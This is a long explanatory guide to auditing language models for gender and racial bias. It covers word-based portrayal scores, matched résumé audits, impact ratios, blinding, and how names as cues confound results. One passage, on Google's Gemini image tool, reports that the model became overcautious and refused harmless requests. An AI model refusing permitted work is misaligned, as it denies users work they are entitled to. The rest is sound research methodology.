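A word counts as typical of women if z is at least 1.96 and as typical of men if z is −1.96 or lower. Suppose "passionate" appears 60 times in 20,000 words about women and 30 times in 20,000 words about men. If the reference text contains the word 10 times in 10,000 words, z is 2.83, so the word counts as typical of women. If the reference text is ten times as long and uses the word at the same rate, z falls to 1.76 and the word no longer counts as typical of women.

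The choice of reference text therefore matters. Cheng and colleagues used the generated text itself. Mickel and colleagues found that this let through common words such as "the", so they gave ordinary English 85 per cent of the weight. They also tuned the strength of the reference to get as many significant words as possible without common ones. The resulting lists are easier to interpret, but because of this tuning, the 1.96 threshold no longer guarantees the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

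### Comparing the word lists

Mickel and colleagues made four word lists for each occupation and model. Two came from prompts that didn't specify a gender, one for the women the model wrote about and one for the men. The other two came from prompts that asked for a woman or a man. They then tested whether the first two lists resembled the second two.

They measured resemblance with word embeddings, which place words used in similar contexts close together. The Chamfer distance from list C to list T takes each word in C, finds the distance d to the nearest word in T, and averages the results:

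CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) × Σ min d(c, t)

where the sum runs over the words c in C, and the minimum is over the words t in T. Let W be the list for requested women and M the list for requested men. The Subset Representational Bias Score of a list S is

score(S) = CH(S, W) − CH(S, M)

The score is negative when S is closer to the words for requested women and positive when it is closer to the words for requested men. The words in the table are among those that distinguished GPT-4o-mini's engineers, but the distances are invented to show how to read the sign.

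| Word, when the prompt named no gender | Distance to nearest word in W | Distance to nearest word in M |
|---|---|---|
| "empowered" (women) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "young" (women) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "startup" (men) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "technical" (men) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The women's list scores 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25, and the men's list scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If the model wrote much the same biography for every engineer and picked the gender at random, the two scores should be about equal.

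In the real data, the descriptions of women and men differed in every occupation tested, and the average difference was highly significant for all three models. The descriptions differed in similar ways whether or not the prompt mentioned gender. Words related to empathy, yoga, passion, diversity and advocacy tended to appear in descriptions of women, and words related to sports in descriptions of men.

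Mickel and colleagues tested only occupations where each gender made up at least 10 per cent of the outputs. This left fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations and excluded the most one-sided ones.

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, the share of women rose and the descriptions became more gendered. The women's lists moved closer to those for requested women (p = 0.034), and the men's lists moved closer to those for requested men (p = 0.037). The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence that a difference exists. Both p-values are just below 0.05, and the lists for GPT-4o-mini may be longer, as they are for software engineers. Longer lists are more likely to produce exact matches, which have a distance of zero.

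### How far to trust a word-based score

Some of the measured difference may come simply from first names and gender words. Mickel and colleagues removed pronouns before they computed the score, but they don't report removing first names or words such as "female" and "male". Their lists for software engineers contain all of these. A list that includes "Ava" and "female" will be close to the list for requested women, whatever the rest of the biography says. A researcher who uses the score should recompute it without such words.

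Another weakness is that the score relies on embeddings from Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single position regardless of context. The word "stem" is typical of GPT-4o-mini's women software engineers because it stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but Word2Vec gives it the same position as the stem of a plant. Embeddings of this kind also pick up associations between gender and occupation from the text they are built on, as van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note in *Generating the Modal Worker*. The score may therefore share some of the bias it is meant to measure.

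Other measures of portrayal can give a different result. Gadhia and colleagues scored OLMo 3's narratives for positive tone, how favourably they presented the person, and variety. When the model chose the gender itself, stories about women and men scored similarly. This doesn't contradict the word lists, since a flattering stereotype leaves the tone positive. But it shows that different words need not mean less favourable treatment.

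Someone must also judge whether a difference is harmful, because a score can't determine that. Mickel and colleagues argue that if only women's biographies mention advocacy and diversity, readers may come to see fixing inequality as women's job. One could reply that many women engineers do such work, and that a biography without it would be less realistic. Mickel and colleagues support their interpretation with social science research on stereotypes, but they did not test how the biographies affect readers or compare them with biographies written by people.

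### Raising the count without changing the portraits

Suppose a model writes 1,000 biographies of engineers, 150 of them about women, and 60 per cent of those 150 tell the same story of a woman who overcame every barrier through determination. The developer trains the model until 500 of the biographies are about women but changes nothing else. The count is now at parity, but the number of stereotyped biographies has risen from 90 to 300. Mickel and colleagues warn that a developer who optimises only the count spreads whatever portrayals the model already produces.

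Efforts to counter stereotypes can also create new patterns in how people are portrayed. In Cheng and colleagues' data, "independent" was a distinguishing word for GPT-3.5's personas of women but never for its personas of men, and "leader" and "powerful" were distinguishing words only for its Black personas. The researchers suspect that attempts to reduce bias caused this. They argue that mentioning independence only when describing women implies that independence is unusual in a woman.

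It is unclear whether developers deliberately raised the share of women. Mickel and colleagues suspect that they did, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini. The example answers used in OLMo 3's first stage of post-training had only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, and they mostly associated the occupations studied with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that this data cannot explain the shift.

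Google acknowledged tuning an image generator to show a range of people. In February 2024 it added images of people to its Gemini app, and within three weeks users were sharing historically inaccurate images. When asked for a Founding Father of America, Gemini produced people who appeared to be Black, Asian or Indigenous. It also drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Google paused the feature and explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

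The original aim was reasonable because, as Raghavan points out, someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want to see more than one ethnicity. But a count pooled over all prompts would have given a diverse football team and a diverse group of Nazi soldiers equally good scores. Mickel and colleagues measured stereotyped description, and the problem here was historical inaccuracy, but in both cases the number of people from each group was a poor guide to whether the output was acceptable.

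### Why counts still matter

Counting is still useful because absence can itself be a harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) includes under-exposure among representational harms, and *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of image generator users, lists erasure separately from stereotyping. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research finding that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to think they could enter it, and that role models who defy a stereotype increase motivation.

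In their own audit, they generated over 1.5 million personas with four models and compared them with the US workforce in 41 occupations. The personas under-represented Black workers by 9 percentage points on average and included almost none in many occupations.

A matched audit cannot detect this kind of omission, because the researcher decides who appears. Yet people who ask for a story, a lesson or a set of imaginary customers often leave the model to choose the characters' groups. Mickel and colleagues say that most users don't specify a group. They give no usage data, but the claim is plausible for creative and educational writing.

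A portrayal score can also miss bias, since it needs enough text about a group to analyse. Mickel and colleagues had to leave non-binary people out of their word comparison because the models so rarely wrote about them, and only the count showed that they were missing.

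## Building a matched audit

To build a matched audit, a researcher chooses a decision, collects base profiles, removes existing signs of identity from them and inserts identity cues to create versions of each profile. After checking that the model can recognise the cues, the researcher asks it the same question about every version and compares the answers across the versions of each profile.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues followed these steps with real applications for teaching jobs in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which covered eight models. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers eleven: four from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and two from Mistral. All eleven date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe old models, but the procedure works equally well on new ones.

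### Choosing the decision and the profiles

An audit should test a decision that people already use the model for, or plausibly will, because a result for one task may not hold for another. Gaebler and colleagues chose the first screening of applicants for teaching jobs. They obtained 1,373 applications to a large Texas school district through a public records request, kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, and converted both into text. As far as they know, the district does not use algorithms to assess applicants, so they simulated a possible use of the models.

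Real applications have the varied quality, odd formatting and gaps that a screening tool would have to handle. But they are hard to obtain and contain private information, and these came from a single employer.

Researchers who invent profiles have more control and can cover more jobs. Gao and colleagues built theirs around 6,006 real job postings and took schools and past employers from databases to suit each posting's area and industry. Keita and colleagues took a middle course, starting from 2,484 public résumés in 24 occupational categories. The person who uploaded the résumés describes them as examples from a commercial résumé site. Nearly all of them give every employer as "Company Name", so a famous employer could not influence the result.

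Invented profiles can all be too good. For *Beyond the Name* (2026), Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés that met every mandatory requirement of the job and most of the desirable ones. Most of the models they tested shortlisted every candidate, so those models' decisions could not differ between groups. A study of yes-or-no decisions needs borderline candidates, for whom a small change in the model's assessment can change the decision.

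The number of base profiles matters as well as the number of versions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, combined 12 profiles with 40 names in each of three fields, producing 480 versions per field. That is plenty of data on those 12 profiles, but as they acknowledge, it is a narrow basis for conclusions about other applicants.

### Removing existing signs of identity

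A real application already contains signs of the applicant's identity, which may contradict the cue a researcher adds. For example, a researcher might put a man's name on an application whose author mentions being a mother.

Gaebler and colleagues removed names, titles such as "Mrs", and third-person pronouns. The pronouns appeared even in interviews because applicants often quoted what students or colleagues had said about them. The researchers also used fixed placeholders to replace mentions of a husband or wife, being a mother or father, and race or ethnic background.

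A historically Black college or a women's college signals the group of its graduates. Gaebler and colleagues therefore replaced every college with one of three large Texas universities of similar rank, chosen at random regardless of the assigned group. This keeps the college from contradicting the assigned group, but it also erases real differences in where the applicants studied.

People make mistakes when they redact by hand, so the finished versions need an automatic check. Keita and colleagues used a program that ignored the inserted cues and rejected any résumé whose versions differed in any other way. All 2,484 résumés passed.

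### Inserting the cue

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of the 801 applications, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two genders, for a total of 6,408. They gave each version one of 20 full names for its group, drawn from North Carolina's voter file. They kept real first and last names together to avoid implausible combinations, such as a first name associated with one Asian ethnicity and a surname associated with another. They then changed the title and every third-person pronoun in the résumé and interview to match.

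This is already a small bundle of cues, because the name, title and pronouns all signal gender. Keita and colleagues' versions also had descriptive wording and a clause about the candidate's affiliations. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic".

A larger bundle is closer to a real résumé, where several signs of identity usually appear together. But any part of it could cause a difference in the model's answers. With the whole bundle, all five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, which could be a response to gender or to the word "decisive". The gap was between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent, depending on the model and the recruiter role it had to play.

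To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and gave each a male or a female header (name, title and pronouns) and, independently, the male or the female wording. The table shows how much each change raised the estimated salary when four of the models played a recruiter with four to ten years of experience.

| Model | Male instead of female header | Male instead of female wording | Both changes |
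|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

An auditor who used only the full bundle would have reported a gender gap in all four models. For GPT-4o-mini, the experiment found no significant effect of the header, and the wording accounts for the gap. Whether an effect of wording is bias depends on the wording. Some phrases, such as "business leader", could be real information about a candidate. But women whose referees call them "empathetic" would lose money even if their names had no effect.

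The racial cues in the same study are harder to interpret. Each group had a single affiliation clause, and the Arab, Asian and Hispanic clauses also mentioned a language. An extra language could be a legitimate advantage, so Keita and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of race from the effect of the clause's content when they compare these groups.

Varying a single cue gives a result that is easier to interpret, but it applies only to that cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that the effects of different cues for the same group only partly overlapped. If the budget allows, a crossed design is best because it measures the effects of the cues together and separately in one experiment.

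### Checking that the model recognises the cue

If a model does not connect a name with any group, equal treatment of that name is no evidence that the model treats the groups equally. Researchers therefore run a manipulation check by showing the model each version in a separate request and asking which group the person belongs to.

In most cases in the check by Gaebler and colleagues, the models' answers matched the intended race and gender more than 90 per cent of the time. The exceptions were mainly Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which sometimes refused or wrote something irrelevant. When they did name a race and gender, their answers closely matched the intended ones.

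Results were less even in Keita and colleagues' check of 504 versions. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5 per cent of the time. They identified the Native American versions in 48 per cent of answers and the white versions in only 8 per cent, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and white versions in this study is therefore closer to comparing Black candidates with candidates of unstated race. The white and Native American versions also had the lowest salary ranks on average. Keita and colleagues suggest that this order may partly reflect how clearly a version indicates that the candidate belongs to a minority.

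A manipulation check doesn't settle whether a candidate's group affects a model's ratings. The model may name the group when asked but ignore it when rating the candidate, or it may refuse to guess someone's race but still respond to the name. The check is most useful for interpreting small gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran found no racial or gender contrast that remained significant after statistical correction, but they did not measure how well their models recognised the names, and they list weak recognition as one possible explanation.

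### Fixing the prompt and the outcome

The prompt should resemble what an employer would write, and the researcher should finalize it before seeing any results. Gaebler and colleagues gave the model a description of the teaching job, the résumé and the interview transcript. They asked for a one-paragraph summary of the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, then for ratings from 1 to 5 of the candidate's professionalism, experience and fit. Finally, they asked the model to rate whether the candidate should be hired, from 1 ("Definitely would not hire") to 5 ("Definitely would hire"). The main analysis used only this last rating. The researchers included the earlier steps because models tend to give better answers when they first work through the material in writing.

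A prompt that draws attention to the cue can exaggerate its effect. Keita and colleagues asked for each salary three times, once "based on the entire profile", once "based on the name only", and once in a request that mentioned the name and pronouns. The model received the full profile even when told to use only the name. When GPT-4o-mini played the less experienced recruiter, the gap between men and women was $899 with the entire-profile instruction and $1,774 with the name-only instruction. The name-only gap was larger in eight of the ten combinations of model and recruiter role. Since few employers would ask for a salary based on a name, Keita and colleagues treat that instruction as a stress test.

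The researcher should repeat part of the audit with other prompts, since results from one prompt may not hold for others. Gaebler and colleagues made four paraphrases by having GPT-4 translate the prompt into a foreign language and back. They also tried leaving out the summary, leaving out the interview, and telling the model to follow federal guidelines on employment discrimination. In another variant, they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was trying to match teachers to students. The pattern of ratings stayed broadly the same throughout, although they tried these variants only on GPT-3.5.

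The outcome can be a yes-or-no decision, a rating, a salary or a ranking. A yes-or-no answer corresponds directly to the decision an employer makes, while a rating can show smaller differences. Ratings and rankings can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Researchers also need a rule for unusable answers. Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable rating in 25.7 per cent of cases, and this happened 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian than for white versions. If a researcher drops these answers, the remaining Asian and white versions no longer come from the same set of applications. For the other ten models the rate was below 2 per cent, and Gaebler and colleagues judged the missing ratings safe to ignore.

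### Comparing versions of the same profile

The comparison at the heart of a matched audit is a subtraction within each profile. If profile i receives the rating A(i) with one group's cue and B(i) with the other's, then for n profiles

gap = (1/n) × Σ [A(i) − B(i)]

With yes-or-no decisions coded as 1 and 0, this equals the (b − c)/n formula for discordant pairs. A strong application raises both ratings equally, so its strength cancels out. Gaebler and colleagues estimated the gap with a regression on race and gender. Because every application appears in all eight versions, each group consists of the same 801 applications. They also accounted for the dependence among the eight versions of each application, because treating them as eight independent applicants would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

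The cancellation fails if the groups end up with different applications, which can happen by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring audit with reworded instructions, using only some of the combinations of name and application. Their schedule for assigning names gave the Black names to weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. With one rewording, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43. This gap looked like strong discrimination, but when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording was indistinguishable from zero.

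They also tested their analysis by planting disparities of known size in their medical triage data. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the smaller estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. A finding of no bias is more convincing when a test like this shows that the audit would have detected bias.

Some researchers add a version with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored named résumés lower than the nameless control, and others scored them higher. One model, Gemini-fast, rated an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none. If the researchers had compared only the Black-named version with the control, they might have mistaken a general effect of names for a racial one. A nameless version helps show whether one group gains or another loses, but researchers still have to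 compare the groups with each other.

### The impact ratio on the same applications

Gaebler and colleagues also applied a simpler test, the impact ratio, to the 801 original applications. This ratio compares the rates at which a system selects members of different groups, using real applicants who are not matched. New York City requires impact ratios in its audits of hiring software, and US regulators treat a ratio of 80 per cent or less as a warning sign.

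Using ratings from 1 to 5 to select people requires choosing a threshold. Gaebler and colleagues tried three thresholds, and the results for GPT-3.5 depended on which one they used.

| Lowest rating that counts as selected | Women and men | Black, Hispanic and white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Close to parity | Close to parity |
| 4 | Close to parity | White applicants selected more often |
| 5 | Women selected more often | Black and Hispanic applicants selected more often |

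The estimates were also imprecise. Only about 80 of the applicants were Hispanic, for example, so a few ratings could change that group's result considerably. When the researchers repeated the calculation for all eleven models, the ratios varied widely, largely because some models gave much higher scores than others. Almost every model would have raised concern under the 80 per cent rule for at least one threshold.

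Even a precise impact ratio could not have shown whether the model was biased, because the groups contained different people. Suppose a model ignores names and selects everyone with at least five years of experience. If 60 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women have that much, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 75 per cent. A matched audit of this model would find no gap, because changing the name doesn't change the years of experience. The women and minority applicants in Texas may likewise have been more or less qualified than the others.

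The matched audit gave clearer results. The models rated the female versions of the applications moderately higher than the male versions. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions higher than white ones, though these differences varied more between models and were smaller for Mistral's. The gaps in hiring rates were a few percentage points and were largest at the highest thresholds. The particular names made little difference beyond the groups they signalled. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training meant to correct biases caused these advantages, but they did not test this.

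The two results do not conflict. The impact ratio describes what would happen to this pool of applicants at a given threshold, including any effect of their qualifications. The matched audit isolates the effect of the name, title and pronouns. An employer needs the impact ratio to know who would get the jobs and the matched audit to know whether the model responds to an applicant's apparent race.

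### What happens when the names are removed

One remedy is blinding, which means removing names, pronouns and other clear signs of identity from an application before the model reads it. A blinded system will always pass an audit that changes only those details, because every version of a profile becomes the same text.

When Gaebler and colleagues blinded the original applications, the impact ratios changed little. Most of the measured difference between groups must therefore have come from what remained in the applications. That could have been qualifications, or details that are associated with race or gender but irrelevant to teaching.

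To find out how much information about identity remained, they converted the blinded texts into embeddings and trained a statistical model to predict each applicant's race and gender. Its predictions were highly accurate, and in the published version they were almost as accurate for blinded applications as for the originals. The remaining clues might include a job that mostly women do or a dialect associated with one ethnic group. The result shows that the information is in the text, but not that the language models used it when they rated the applicants.

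Later experiments tested that further step, with mixed results. Chen and Xiao varied only a section on community work, activities and interests, keeping even the candidate's languages the same. Overall, the models they evaluated recognised the intended ethnic background in about 76 per cent of cases. They did so in 100 per cent of cases with obvious clues, but in only 9 to 69 per cent with faint ones, depending on the model. Yet any common difference in suitability scores between minority and Anglo-Australian versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

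In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in Singapore. They made 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés, all without names, and signalled ethnicity and gender through languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities. The 18 models they tested could infer both, and systematically favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and white men. The studies differ in their models, cues and jobs, so neither establishes how a blinded system will behave elsewhere.

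The information that remains after blinding also varies by group. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German résumés written by language models, found that gender was still easy to predict after the researchers had anonymised the text and made its grammar gender-neutral, but ethnicity was not. To audit a blinded system properly, a researcher has to put the cue in something the redaction leaves unchanged, such as the hobbies or word choice.

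### An early audit of many decisions

Gaebler and colleagues examined one decision in depth. An influential earlier study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 decision questions, from granting a visa or a loan to approving an organ transplant. The model is long out of date, but the design shows how to run a broad audit without collecting real applications.

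The researchers had a language model suggest 96 decisions and write a short description of a person for each, with gaps for age, race and gender. Every question had to have a yes-or-no answer, and "yes" had to be the better outcome for the person. The researchers rejected 26 of the templates. Some involved children and would have produced phrases like "a 90-year-old child". In others, such as whether to issue a weather warning, "yes" did not clearly benefit anyone. Human raters then scored a sample of the questions for quality, and the average was 4.76 out of 5.

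Tamkin and colleagues combined nine ages, three genders and five races to produce 135 versions of each question, or 9,450 in all. In another set of prompts, they stated the age but signalled race and gender only through a name.

Instead of sampling one answer, they read the probability of "yes" directly from the model. If p is that probability as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then

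log-odds = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The discrimination score for a group is the average difference between its log-odds and those of a white man aged 60. The researchers estimated it with a regression that allowed the effect to vary between questions. A positive score means that the model favours the group. If the white man's probability of success is 50 per cent, a score of 1 puts the group's at 73 per cent. If his is 95 per cent, the same score puts the group's at only 98 per cent, so a large score can make little practical difference when nearly everyone succeeds.

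Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were much smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the race, and for Black names the difference was no longer statistically significant. The overall pattern held when the questions were rewritten in other styles, though emotional wording made the effects larger and a formal list of facts made them smaller.

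Adding a warning that discrimination is illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographic details, reduced the average score to about 0.15. The model's answers still had a correlation of about 0.92 with its original ones, so it had not started giving everyone the same answer.

This breadth made the study less realistic. A language model wrote a paragraph describing each person, whereas an employer or a bank would supply a résumé or a loan file. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with not testing combinations such as race and gender together. They also warn that a good result on their questions is not enough to justify letting a model make such decisions.

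## Choosing the cue: what a name tells the model

The versions in a matched audit should differ only in the group they signal, but first names rarely differ in just that way. "Lakisha" suggests a Black woman, but it may also suggest something about her age and her parents' education, and it probably appears less often than "Emily" in the text a model learned from. An auditor who finds a gap between the two names doesn't yet know which of these differences the model responded to.

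### Class, origin and age

The best-known evidence on names and class comes from Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*. They used the birth records of more than sixteen million children born in California between 1961 and 2000, and measured how distinctively Black each name was with an index:

Black name index = 100 × P(name | Black) ÷ [P(name | Black) + P(name | white)]

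P(name | Black) is the share of Black babies who received the name in a given year, and P(name | white) is the share of white babies who did. The index is 50 if the two shares are equal and 80 if the name is four times as common among Black babies. If there are four white babies for every Black one, a name with an index of 80 belongs to equal numbers of Black and white babies, so the index is not the percentage of people with that name who are Black.

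Black and white parents chose fairly similar names in the 1960s, but their choices diverged sharply in the early 1970s. The average index for Black babies rose from 60.9 in 1961–67 to 71.0 in 1989–2000. The link with class developed later, in the 1980s and 1990s, when the mothers who chose distinctively Black names were increasingly likely to be young, poor and unmarried, with little education. Such a name is therefore a stronger signal of family background for someone born in 1995 than for someone born in 1970.

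Fryer and Levitt call names a strong signal of socio-economic status for the younger generation. But the family circumstances they could measure explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in the index among Black children, so a name is a poor guide to any one family's circumstances.

Birth records also can't show what a reader infers from a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that the employers in their experiment inferred social class. *Race and Class Perceptions of Names* (2022), by Crabtree and colleagues, describes the literature as divided and points out that people often misperceive economic reality. Keita and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Crabtree and others, say that a name also signals education, income and citizenship.

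Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested the names used in their audit of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. Ten volunteers rated 30 full names, five for each gender in each of three racial groups. The volunteers identified the intended race in every rating. They read the Black names as lower in status in 56 per cent of ratings, and the white names in none. In 95 per cent of ratings of the Hispanic names, they assumed the person was born abroad, so a comparison of Hispanic and white names mixes ethnicity with immigrant origin.

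Ten volunteers recruited by the researchers are a weak basis for exact percentages. Ratings of the same names by four language models are more useful. All four models identified the intended race every time, but they disagreed about class. One rated 93 per cent of the Black names as lower in status, while another rated none of them that way. The same name can therefore signal class to one model and not to another, and a test on people can't show which models pick up the signal.

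Names also suggest age, because naming fashions change. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) takes Black women's names from three published sources. One set includes Bessie, Hattie and Mamie, and another includes Jamya and Taniyah. Names from the first set would look odd on a résumé with a recent graduation date, for reasons unrelated to race.

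### How clearly a name signals race

Names also differ in how reliably people connect them with a race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 correspondence experiments since 1970 that used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five tested how people perceived the names. More than a third reused the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment or from another published list.

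Gaddis then ran such a test with 7,881 online workers in the United States. The names came from New York birth records, which list the mother's race and education. Each worker saw 20 first names, with or without surnames, and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each. The table shows how often their answers matched the race that researchers would have intended the name to signal, averaged over all surname conditions.

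| Education of mothers who chose the name | Black names recognised | White names recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

The Black names that people recognise best are the ones that less educated mothers choose. A researcher who keeps only clearly recognisable names will therefore tend to compare lower-class Black names with higher-class white ones.

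Surnames also affect how often people recognise a first name as Black. People recognised the Black first names 75.0 per cent of the time with no surname, 82.5 per cent with a typically Black surname such as Washington, and 66.5 per cent with a typically white one. Even with a Black surname, a quarter of the Black first names were recognised less than 75 per cent of the time. More than 95 per cent of people recognised DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black names, but fewer than 65 per cent recognised Bria.

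An audit can understate discrimination when employers don't recognise the race a name is meant to signal. Suppose employers call back applicants they believe to be Black four percentage points less often, and nothing else about a name affects them. An audit would find a gap of 3.7 points using names that 91.8 per cent of employers recognise as Black, but only 2.4 points using names that 59.5 per cent recognise, although the employers are equally biased in both cases.

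This may have happened in practice. Gaddis describes three experiments on for-profit college degrees, run at about the same time and in many of the same cities, with quite different findings on race. One, which signalled Black applicants with generic or white first names and Black surnames, found no racial discrimination. Gaddis acknowledges that the studies differed in other ways, so the names are only a possible explanation.

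### Rarity and the number of tokens

A language model's response to a name may depend on how the name is split into tokens, an influence with no close equivalent in people. A common name is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examined 5,748 American first names and found that white names and male names were the most likely to be single tokens. A gap between a model's responses to white and Black names could therefore be partly due to differences in token count.

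To separate the two explanations, An and Rudinger gave models multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the right answer should not depend on a character's name. They varied the words in the wrong answers and recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing each word. When the character was called Nichelle, for example, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases. They calculated this rate for 736 words and 686 names.

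They then tested whether a simple rule could sort names into two groups from these rates alone. If the model treated both groups alike, the rule would be right about half the time. For BERT, one of the models tested, it was right nearly every time for most pairs of groups. The rule could separate Black women's names from white women's names when all were single tokens, so race mattered even when the number of tokens was the same. It could also separate single-token from three-token names when all belonged to Black women, so the number of tokens also mattered within one group.

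The rule detects any consistent difference, however harmless, so its accuracy doesn't measure how much worse one group fares. An and Rudinger tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019, and the results were weaker for the last two. The study shows that token length can confound a name audit, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect in current models.

Token length also depends on the model. "Nancy" is one token for BERT but two for RoBERTa and GPT-2, so a set of names that is balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another. An and Rudinger gave BERT extra training on examples in which every group and token length appeared equally often, but the differences in how it treated names largely remained. They concluded that the model had learned them mainly in pretraining.

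Rare names can also be easy to read. Morla and colleagues' volunteers rated the Black names less familiar than the white ones (3.01 against 3.95 on a five-point scale) but easier to pronounce (4.89 against 4.60). Using a name's length or rarity to estimate how hard it is to read would have put the two groups in the wrong order.

### Four cues for the same group

If names have so many side effects, another cue might seem safer. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They started with 501 questions from users who wanted to know whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They expanded these into 14,440 basic prompts and then signalled a Black or white user in four ways:

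- a first name, in a note presented as the chatbot's memory of the user
- an explicit statement in the same kind of note, such as that the user is a Black male
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, in place of standard English

Every cue except the dialect also signalled gender. The researchers gave the resulting 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

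For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave with no cue. They then correlated these shifts between cues, where a correlation of 1 means that two cues changed the answers in the same pattern. The correlation was about 0.99 between names from the three lists and 0.84 between names and explicit statements. Earlier conversations correlated with the other cues at about 0.7, and dialect at only 0.49.

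The 0.99 is less reassuring than it looks, because Black names and white names also agreed with each other at about 0.99. Most of the change in the answers must therefore have come from adding any name at all. Across all the cues, answers to different groups under the same cue agreed at 0.98, while answers to the same group under different cues agreed at 0.66, so the form of the cue affected the models more than the race it signalled. Some disagreement between cues would be expected even if the model ignored race, because a short note, a long conversation and a reworded question change a prompt in different ways.

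A more direct test is whether the cues agree about which group does better. Tonneau and colleagues compared outcomes for Black and white users in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of them, at least two cues gave opposite results, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. An audit using only one cue would have reached the opposite conclusion from most cues in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

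Names rarely disagreed with the majority of cues, but this doesn't make them the correct cue, because the majority depends on which cues the researchers chose to include. Many of the gaps were also small. The largest ones for dialect were in OLMo 2, where the outcome for Black users was 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 times that for white users, depending on the task. A reversal between two gaps close to zero is a small difference, though it would still change the main finding of an audit that reported only the direction.

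### Whether the model notices the cue

Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often the models classified users with a Black cue as Black. For names, it gives the range across the three lists.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
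| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | Close to 0% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

These rates for names are far below those in other studies. The models Morla and colleagues tested recognised every Black name, and most of those Gaebler and colleagues checked were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Both studies used full names, whereas Tonneau and colleagues used first names alone and placed them before an unrelated question. Whether a model recognises a name therefore depends on how the name is presented, so a manipulation check should use the same prompt format as the audit.

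A cue can have an effect even when recognition is low. OLMo 2 never classified a dialect speaker as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It must have responded to the wording itself, without any racial label that the test could detect.

One candidate is the prompts' reading difficulty, which Tonneau and colleagues scored with a standard formula that estimates the school grade needed to read a text. The type of cue accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in these scores. Earlier conversations raised the grade level and dialect lowered it. Reading level helped to predict the models' answers in all nine combinations of task and model. The race that the model inferred helped to predict them in seven, and in those seven its effect was larger than that of the race the researchers had intended to signal. These results are correlations, and the models' stated guesses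 about race may not reflect what influenced their answers, but the results suggest that the intended label is a poor description of what the model received.

### Dialect as a cue

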